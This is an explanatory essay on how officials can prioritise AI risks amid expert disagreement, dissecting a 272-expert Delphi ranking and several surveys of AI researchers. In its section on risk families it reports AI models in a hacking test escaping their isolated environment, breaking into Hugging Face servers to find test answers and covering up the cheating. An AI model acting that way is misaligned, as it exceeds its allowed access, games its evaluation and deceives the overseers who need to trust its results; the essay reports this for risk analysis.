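# Expert disagreement over which AI risks matter most, and how to act under it

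## The decision to be made and the terms it needs

Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 documented artificial intelligence (AI) risks from 74 earlier frameworks and could sort most of them into 24 groups. No government, foundation or laboratory has the money, staff or legislative time to work on all of these at once. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the 24 groups. They start from the point, made in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. Somebody must decide which risks get a share of this year's fixed budget and which get nothing.

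Experts give conflicting answers about which AI risks matter most. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI far smarter than humans, says that building such a system with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Other sceptics say that talk of doomsday distracts from harms that are already happening. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for US public radio, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two camps.

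A measure against one risk can make another worse, so an official cannot settle the disagreement by giving each adviser a share of the budget. According to TVW, some sceptics fear that rules written to prevent a catastrophe would favour the technology giants over smaller competitors. That would bring about the centralised control that worries LeCun.

### Severity, likelihood and importance

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Saeri and colleagues measure it on five levels. A "substantial" harm, for example, means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of USD 1 million to 100 million, while a "catastrophic" one means more than a million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage. The word "catastrophic" is of little use without its threshold, because harms made up of many small cases can also meet it. The FBI put US losses from internet scams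 and crime at almost USD 21 billion in 2025, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on a Stanford review of AI. Five years at that rate would come to more than USD 100 billion, though AI accounts for only part of the sum.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a stated harm happens by a stated date. Public warnings tend to leave out part of this. Scher summarises one survey of AI researchers as finding about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if people keep building it, which gives a harm and a probability but no date. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He cautioned that, without more work on safeguards, swarming AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could be capable of seizing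 the internet within six to twelve months. As reported, this warning has a date but no probability, and it concerns what the agents could do, not what they will do. Nobody can compare the likelihood of the two harms until someone fills these gaps.

*Importance* is how much is at stake, taking severity and likelihood together. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a harm of 100 units with a likelihood of 40% has an importance of 40. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that grew out of the governments' AI Safety Summit of 2023, defines "risk" as the combination of probability and severity. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organisation ranks its risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divides its effort in proportion to the expected harm. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out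 what the effort would achieve, who is already working on the problem, and timing.

### Tractability, neglectedness and urgency

*Tractability* is how much a given amount of effort would reduce a risk, and it depends on the measure taken as much as on the risk. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised viewers' accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed the fakes. For fake intimate images, they see more promise in removing sexual content from a model's training data. AI-generated fakes therefore look less tractable to an agency that can only require labels than to one that can influence training.

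*Neglectedness* is how little effort a risk already receives. Even a well-known risk can be neglected, and the essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives pandemics as the example. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, yet governments have not followed most of the advice of at least 11 high-level panels since 2009. For AI, Bengio and colleagues compare known spending on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, with investment in the technology. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was USD 33.9 billion in 2024. This comparison is a weak measure because a funder needs to know what the next million would buy. It could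 also soon be out of date, because the OpenAI Foundation has pledged USD 25 billion to a set of causes that includes AI resilience.

*Urgency* is how much a decision-maker loses by dealing with a risk later instead of now. People often use the word to mean importance, but the more important of two risks can be the less urgent. Labour-market disruption and the release of a dangerous open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, are an example. Bengio and colleagues expect evidence of AI's effects on work to emerge gradually. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can strip out its safeguards. The illustrative figures below are for an official who can pay for a programme on one of these risks now and a programme on the other, at the same cost, in two years.

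| Illustrative figures, in units of harm | Labour-market disruption | Dangerous open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 100 | 50 |
| Likelihood | 40% | 20% |
| Importance (severity × likelihood) | 40 | 10 |
| Harm averted if the programme starts now | 10 | 6 |
| Harm averted if it starts in two years | 9 | 1 |
| Urgency (loss from waiting) | 1 | 5 |

Labour disruption is four times as important here. If the official starts with it, the two programmes together avert 10 + 1 = 11 units of harm. Starting with the open-weight release averts 6 + 9 = 15. When both programmes will go ahead and cost the same, the best order depends only on urgency, not importance.

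The weakest figure is the 9 for the labour programme's effect if it is delayed. The effect would fall further if the harm to workers were already under way and hard to undo, which is possible. Infobae reports a Stanford estimate that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Anthropic's researchers found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no rise in unemployment. In Denmark, there was no effect on earnings or hours. If delay cut the labour programme's effect from 10 to 5, the two orders would both total 11 units.

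### The families of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, by how the harm comes about. In *misuse*, people use an AI system to do harm. For example, fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to persuade company executives to authorise transfers of millions.

A *malfunction* occurs when an AI system fails or behaves in a way that its makers and users did not intend. A mild example is citing a non-existent precedent in a legal brief. The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop it in time. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face,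 a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers, though nobody had told them to. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had now come together in a real system.

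Part of the shift comes from different definitions. The February report counted an event as loss of control only if regaining control was extremely costly or impossible, while the UN panel asks whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. People eventually stopped the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't meet the February standard. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of technological alarm see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though they accept that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. Someone with a budget for containment doesn't need to settle the question of volition, because the servers needed the same protection either way.

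*Structural risk* arises from how AI changes markets, work, institutions or the distribution of power. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, although no one had misused the system and it had not malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues call structural risks "systemic risks", but in EU law that term means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

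The families overlap, and each includes present harms. Fraud, for example, is misuse. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 edition, lists bias under malfunctions, but if many employers screened applicants with the same biased model, the discrimination would be structural as well. The distinction between present and future harms is therefore separate, and present harms are not a fourth family. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left fuller treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to others, so a funder who worked from its table of contents could leave out discrimination by accident.

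### Known odds, disputed odds and deep uncertainty

Some likelihoods rest on more evidence than others. *Known odds* come from counting many similar cases. They exist for some AI risks, mostly malfunctions that researchers can trigger repeatedly. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions put to them. A hospital can plan around such a figure, though models often perform differently in use than in tests. The odds of everyday fraud are close to known, but victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment and nobody has comprehensive statistics.

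With *disputed odds*, the parties assign different probabilities to the same event, and better evidence could narrow the gap. AI help for would-be makers of biological weapons is the clearest case. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet early trials comparing people working with and without AI found small or no effects, while a more recent one found that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Some specialists stress that a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues call for larger studies, which would probably change both sides' estimates.

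Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or the possible outcomes, and they share no method for settling the disagreement. Catastrophic loss of control is one example. Experts disagree about which capabilities a system would need, and some expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour long before it matters. AI's long-term effects on work are another example, since economists differ over whether AI will one day do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

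Deep uncertainty can look like known odds because people can always put a percentage on it. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel's probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Multiplying probability by severity gives a 10% estimate from such a panel the same weight as a 10% error rate measured over ten thousand trials.

### Who counts as an expert

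Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems and know best what current methods can do, but that knowledge does not extend to how a labour market adjusts or how a pathogen spreads. Risk and policy specialists, such as biosecurity analysts and economists, understand the areas where harm would occur, but many have no special insight into next year's models. Safety researchers study how AI systems deceive, evade supervision or fail. Many chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, which creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by who joined the group in the first place. Forecasters have a record of scored predictions. The most accurate, known as superforecasters, are usually not specialists in the subject, and they earned their record mainly on questions that resolved within a few years.

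The choice among these groups can determine how the risks are ranked. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises a set of expert interviews from the magazine *WIRED*. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety specialist, warns about AI in nuclear operations. Steph Guerra, a biologist, warns about dangerous pathogens, and Natalie Foster, who works on economic security, warns about automation and its effects on employees. Perhaps each expert best understands the risks in their own field, or perhaps the editors chose them to cover one field each. Either way, the person with the budget needs a comparison across fields, and none of the three warnings provides one.

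Sources can also be less independent than they look. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and appears among *WIRED*'s experts, and at least six of the report's other writers co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. Experts also don't represent the views of the people who bear the harm. In a Pew survey that Infobae cites, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

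### The steps of the decision

1. Read the existing rankings, checking the scale, the threshold and the date behind each number.
2. Find out what the disagreement is about.
3. Weigh the experts and combine their estimates.
4. Choose a rule for acting while the probabilities remain in dispute.
5. Divide the money, staff and time among the risks.
6. Decide what to start now and what to tie to a trigger, an observable event, named in advance, that sets off an action agreed in advance.

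## Reading a ranking of risks: the 2025 study of 272 experts

Few surveys put many AI risks on a single scale. Saeri and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, did so for 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The rounds ran from September to November 2025. In June 2026 the team released the results as a preprint, a paper that has not been through a journal's peer review. They also put the data online and published enough detail for outsiders to check how the ranking was produced.

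### Where the 24 risks come from

The panel rated 24 groups of risks, which fall into seven domains. Slattery and colleagues drew the groups from the AI Risk Repository, their collection of documented risks at MIT.

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups of people |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
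| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
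| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones); dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The way a list groups risks affects how they rank. Slattery and colleagues put each documented risk in the one group that fitted it best, so neighbouring groups overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack or to build weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. The risk that an AI system helps someone make a bioweapon fits both groups.

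The ranking splits false information into three risks: errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts, and disinformation campaigns. But it puts weapons and cyberattacks in a single group, which ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf tool.

Some risks cause others. One is "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Slowing the race might therefore reduce several of the other 23 risks. A score for competitive dynamics alone may not capture that benefit.

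### Who answered and what they were asked

To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The team and its participants nominated 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. The rest of the 272 experts, about 109, came through a public self-nomination form and appeals in professional networks. Of those who stated where they worked, 45% were at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies building the most advanced models.

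The experts chose the risks they knew about and rated only those. In the first round they could add reasons to their ratings. In the second and third they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. One expert raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' responses. Another refused to follow the panel in holding regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for crimes. The team pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to change nothing. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

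MIT FutureTech, where much of the core team works, has published the study's central question. Experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this twice for each risk, once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

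The team then calculated a mean severity for each risk by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each level by its points. Because the points are probabilities, this average is closer to importance than to severity alone. Two risks with the same average can also have very different spreads of points across the levels.

| Illustrative points | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
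|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 3.5 |

The two risks tie on mean severity, although B is three times as likely to end in catastrophe. The levels rise in equal steps from 1 to 5, but the financial losses they represent rise unevenly. "Severe" stops at USD 10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at USD 100 billion. If every severe outcome cost USD 10 billion and every catastrophic one USD 100 billion, the expected loss would be about USD 14 billion for A and USD 32 billion for B, and the lower levels would add almost nothing.

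### The top five and their margins of error

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Experts who knew the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
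| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the answers and recalculating the average each time. They indicate how much the average might have differed if the team had recruited a different set of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

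Any probability between 16.9% and 18.1% lies inside all five intervals. The five averages may still not be equal, since two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little. A rough calculation from the widths of the intervals, treating the groups of raters as separate, puts the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information at about two and a half times its standard error, so that difference is probably real. The gaps between dangerous capabilities and the other three are less than one and a half times their standard errors, so chance could easily account for them.

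The five risks with the highest mean severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other. But a heading on the project's summary page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, names only the top three as the most severe. Power centralisation is left out because it scored 0.02 points below third place. In the paper's executive summary, Saeri and colleagues omit competitive dynamics from their list of the highest-severity risks, although it ties for first place in their table. A funder who took either list literally would drop a risk that the data don't distinguish from the top-ranked ones.

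### How the order changes with the measure

Mean severity is one of several measures that can be calculated from the same answers. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article on the study, gives the 17% figure for environmental harm under business as usual. The figure for misalignment before mitigation is the probability that remained after mitigation plus the amount by which it fell.

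| Measure | Risks at or near the top |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks (3.49 each); power centralisation (3.47); false information (3.44) |
| Probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Dangerous capabilities (21.5%); weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%); power centralisation (18.0%); environmental harm and misalignment (about 17% each) |
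| Probability of catastrophic harm after pragmatic mitigations | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12% each); inequality and unemployment, power centralisation (11% each) |
| Fall in that probability | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (10 points each); weapons and cyberattacks (9); misalignment (8) |
| Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%); power centralisation (23.5%); disinformation and influence (22.1%); loss of consensus reality, dangerous capabilities (21.6% each) |

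Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank near the top on every measure, so an official can rely on that result more than on any exact rank. False information ranks fifth on mean severity but eighth or lower on the probability of catastrophe. Experts expected it to do substantial damage but gave less weight to a catastrophic outcome.

Mitigation changes the order again. Competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm falls only from 17% to 12%. Inequality and unemployment, outside the top five on mean severity, is one of only five risks still above 10%. This ranking is useful for seeing where ordinary, affordable measures would leave the most danger. It doesn't help much with choosing those measures, because the team deliberately left "pragmatic" mitigation vague, so each expert imagined a different package. A precise definition, such as a share of national income, might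 have fixed experts' attention on a number they could not interpret.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the large falls: experts may think the risks easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or a high starting figure may leave more room to drop. Their design cannot separate these, so a large fall does not establish that a risk is tractable. Comparing proportional falls helps a little with the third reason, because it adjusts for the starting figure. Mitigation removes more than half of the probability for competitive dynamics, about 44% for dangerous capabilities and about 29% for environmental harm. These percentages don't measure cost, and lowering one risk by five points for a small sum may be better value than lowering another by ten for a very large one.

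In the vote, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them. If everyone had used all three picks and spread them evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that, but nearly three-quarters of voters did not pick that risk. The ranking also depends on how the list divides the risks. Disinformation received 22.1% and loss of consensus reality 21.6%. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of voters chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both, so a list that merged the two could have ranked the combined risk first.

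Overreliance on AI came 8th in the vote and 20th on mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may be more salient to them, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. One panellist who chose overreliance said that people gradually stop exercising their own judgement and that institutions find this very hard to undo. This supports the second explanation, because deaths and financial losses are poor measures of that kind of harm.

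### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The experts rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the companies that provide computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most of them. They placed responsibility mainly on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 economic sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed.

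The team counted these ratings as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median. Agreement was common at the extremes, with 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings passing this test, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ones. The team did not test the severity ratings for consensus, so the severity ranking is an average, not a consensus. Experts differed most over how many points to assign to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues see disagreement about vulnerability as mainly factual and disagreement about responsibility as mainly a matter of values.

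### What counts as a catastrophe

A 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm includes more than the chance of mass death, because the scale covers ten types of harm. A million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did losses of USD 100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech notes that experts had to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible.

The money threshold is the easiest to reach. The team first set it at USD 10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. Some panellists thought the higher figure was still too low. One read it as USD 20 billion a year for five years and wrote that present-day cyberattacks involving AI far exceed it. If all the panellists had agreed, the probability for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only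 harm that would not have happened without AI, which the published scale does not specify. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning USD 100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall.

The equivalences are also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, although their scale puts it on the same level as one million deaths. The choice of threshold strongly affects the estimated probabilities. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

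The study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, needs the same care. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a reference line and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes 10%.

The 18 probabilities also cannot be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen times 10% is 180%, which cannot be a probability. If the 18 events were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But they are not independent, because one event can count under several headings. If a company rushed out a model without proper tests and someone used it to attack hospitals across a continent, that attack would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.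 If the top five catastrophes all happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. If they were independent, it would be about 63%. The panel never estimated the joint probability, so the study gives no grounds for choosing between these figures.

The percentages in the ranking are also easy to misread as votes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool that re-sorts the risks by different measures, describes its bars as the percentage who chose "catastrophic". But each expert spread points across the levels, so 21.5% is the average number of points they gave to catastrophe. For example, the average would be 20 if every expert gave catastrophe 20 points, or if a fifth of them gave it all their points and the rest gave it none. An official would want to know which is closer to what happened, and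 can check in the open data.

### Limits of the panel and of the question

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and having them rate only their own subjects may add to this selection effect. Saeri and colleagues accept both points, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in Europe or North America. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, though the team collected answers anonymously and the five core researchers did the analysis.

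The number of raters ranged from 163 who knew about lack of transparency to 34 who knew about environmental harm. The finding that environmental harm resists mitigation therefore rests on at most 34 people, about one in eight of the panel. Each risk also had a different set of raters, except in the vote, where the same people were asked about every risk. When weapons specialists give weapons 21% and privacy specialists give privacy a lower figure, part of the difference may come from the specialists rather than the risks.

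A risk may get a low rating because of the scale used. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed, scored low, but none of the ten types of harm on the scale included harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and caution against reading its score as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

The largest gap for a decision-maker is that the panel did not rate how well particular measures would work, their costs or their side effects. It also did not rate how much effort each risk already receives or how urgent each risk is, although the title of Burnham's article calls the top five "the most urgent". Because of the period the ratings cover, a harm that experts expect in 2035 would score low, however large. The last round closed in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack, so the ratings for dangerous capabilities and misalignment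 may already be out of date.

The study still supports treating dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation as leading candidates for attention. It also gives reasons to re-examine environmental harm and inequality before assuming that low-cost measures will deal with them. It gives no basis for dividing a budget in proportion to the scores.

### A checklist for reading a ranking

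1. Write the threshold, the end date and the scenario next to every percentage before quoting it.
2. Look at how the list is divided. Merge groups that describe the same harm, split those that cover very different ones, and see whether the order survives.
3. Find out whether the order reflects an average, the probability of the worst case or a vote. If it depends on the measure, use the one that fits the decision.
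4. Treat risks with heavily overlapping intervals as tied, and ignore differences in the second decimal place.
5. Count the raters for each risk separately, and check whether the same people rated all of them.
6. Ask who would have declined to take part, and in which direction their absence would push the numbers.
7. Do not add probabilities across risks unless someone has estimated how far the events overlap.
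8. List what the ranking leaves out, usually cost, tractability, neglectedness and urgency, and get that information elsewhere before allocating money.

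## Comparing surveys that asked different people different questions

In mid-2024, AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and 3.4% of their answers mentioned existential risk. That December, 51% of the researchers in another survey put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent, at 10% or more. An official who saw only the first figure might cut a programme on catastrophic risk, while one who saw only the second might double it. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk and the second is the share of researchers who put its probability at 10% or more.

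Most of the apparent contradictions between surveys of AI experts come from differences like this one. A smaller part reflects real disagreement, which shows up only after accounting for differences in wording, threshold and sample.

### The six surveys

The research project AI Impacts runs the longest-lasting series of surveys, which began in 2016, according to its notice *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round is now mainly of historical interest, but critics have examined it more closely than any other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals took part in October 2023. The team asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and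 gave different people different versions of the question. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on an outcome that bad.

AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet, gives the details. The team invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

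Between these two rounds, in June 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box, which 3,718 respondents filled in. They read the answers by hand and gave each up to three labels from a list of 51. Malicious use was the most common label, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, or about 126 answers.

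In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk polled the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) announced the results of a 70-question survey of national security professionals in September. Respondents included former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. When they ranked threats to US national security, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The announcement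 gives the size of three specialist groups (42, 42 and 25 people) but no total, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error for these percentages.

The last survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do USD 100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. These answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, are the most recent of the set.

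### What each number counts

The table includes one figure from the Delphi study for comparison.

| Survey and date | Subject of the question | Headline figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Extinction or similar, several versions | 38–51% | Share of people who gave at least a 10% chance |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries you | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% | Share of answers that mentioned the subject |
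| AI Impacts' newer round, December 2024, from Portfolio | Extinction or similar | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Probability |
| The same round | Extinction or similar, all versions | 51% | Share of people who gave at least a 10% chance |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% | Probability |
| Institute for Security and Technology, published September 2026 | Top three threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72% | Share of people who picked it |
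| The same survey | At least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% | Share of people who gave at least a 5% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or USD 100 billion by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Probability (medians) |
| The same panel | When that event would come, if it comes | 25% by 2031, 50% by 2035 | Probability under a condition |
| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | Mean probability under a condition (no additional measures) |

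A share of people is easy to misread as a probability. The 51% from the newer AI Impacts round is the share of researchers who gave extinction a probability of 10% or more, so it doesn't mean that researchers think extinction more likely than not. Similarly, for the national security figure, if 40% of respondents gave at least 5%, the other 60% gave less, or perhaps no answer, so the median was probably below 5%.

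The institute's headline result from the same survey was that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of continued US leadership in AI. Each respondent was comparing their own estimate of the risk with their own limit, so the 61% includes both someone who saw a 1% risk and would tolerate 1% and someone who saw a 30% risk and would tolerate 5%. We can learn from this result whether respondents think the tradeoff is a good one, but little about how large they believe the risk to be.

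Even specialists can misreport what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute once presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced its expert panel, records the correction. The 23% was the panellists' average prediction of the share of their fellow panellists who would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. A panellist who felt certain that progress would be slow could still predict that 23% of the others would choose "rapid".

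A median can also mislead, because people tend to give round numbers. The AI Impacts median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But in 2023, pooling the three direct versions of the question, about 47% of answers were already 10% or higher, and in 2024 the share was 51%. A shift of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from one popular answer to another. The mean for the general question rose much less than the median, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers seem to have become a little more worried, but saying that their concern doubled would greatly overstate the change.

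### Leading questions and open questions

The AI Impacts surveys have attracted the sharpest criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism that would cause it.

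The published results allow a partial test of both complaints. On the question that assumed all-capable machines, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 41% to 51% on the three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. If the assumption had produced the alarming answers, the first figure should have been the highest.

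Dietterich's broader point holds up better. On the question with the assumption, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The direct questions mentioned only the extremely bad one. The mean for that outcome was 9% on the five-outcome question and 16.2% on the general direct question, but the median was 5% on both. Asking about extinction alone seems to have produced more very high answers without changing the typical one. An official who wants the number least affected by this should use the median or the five-outcome question.

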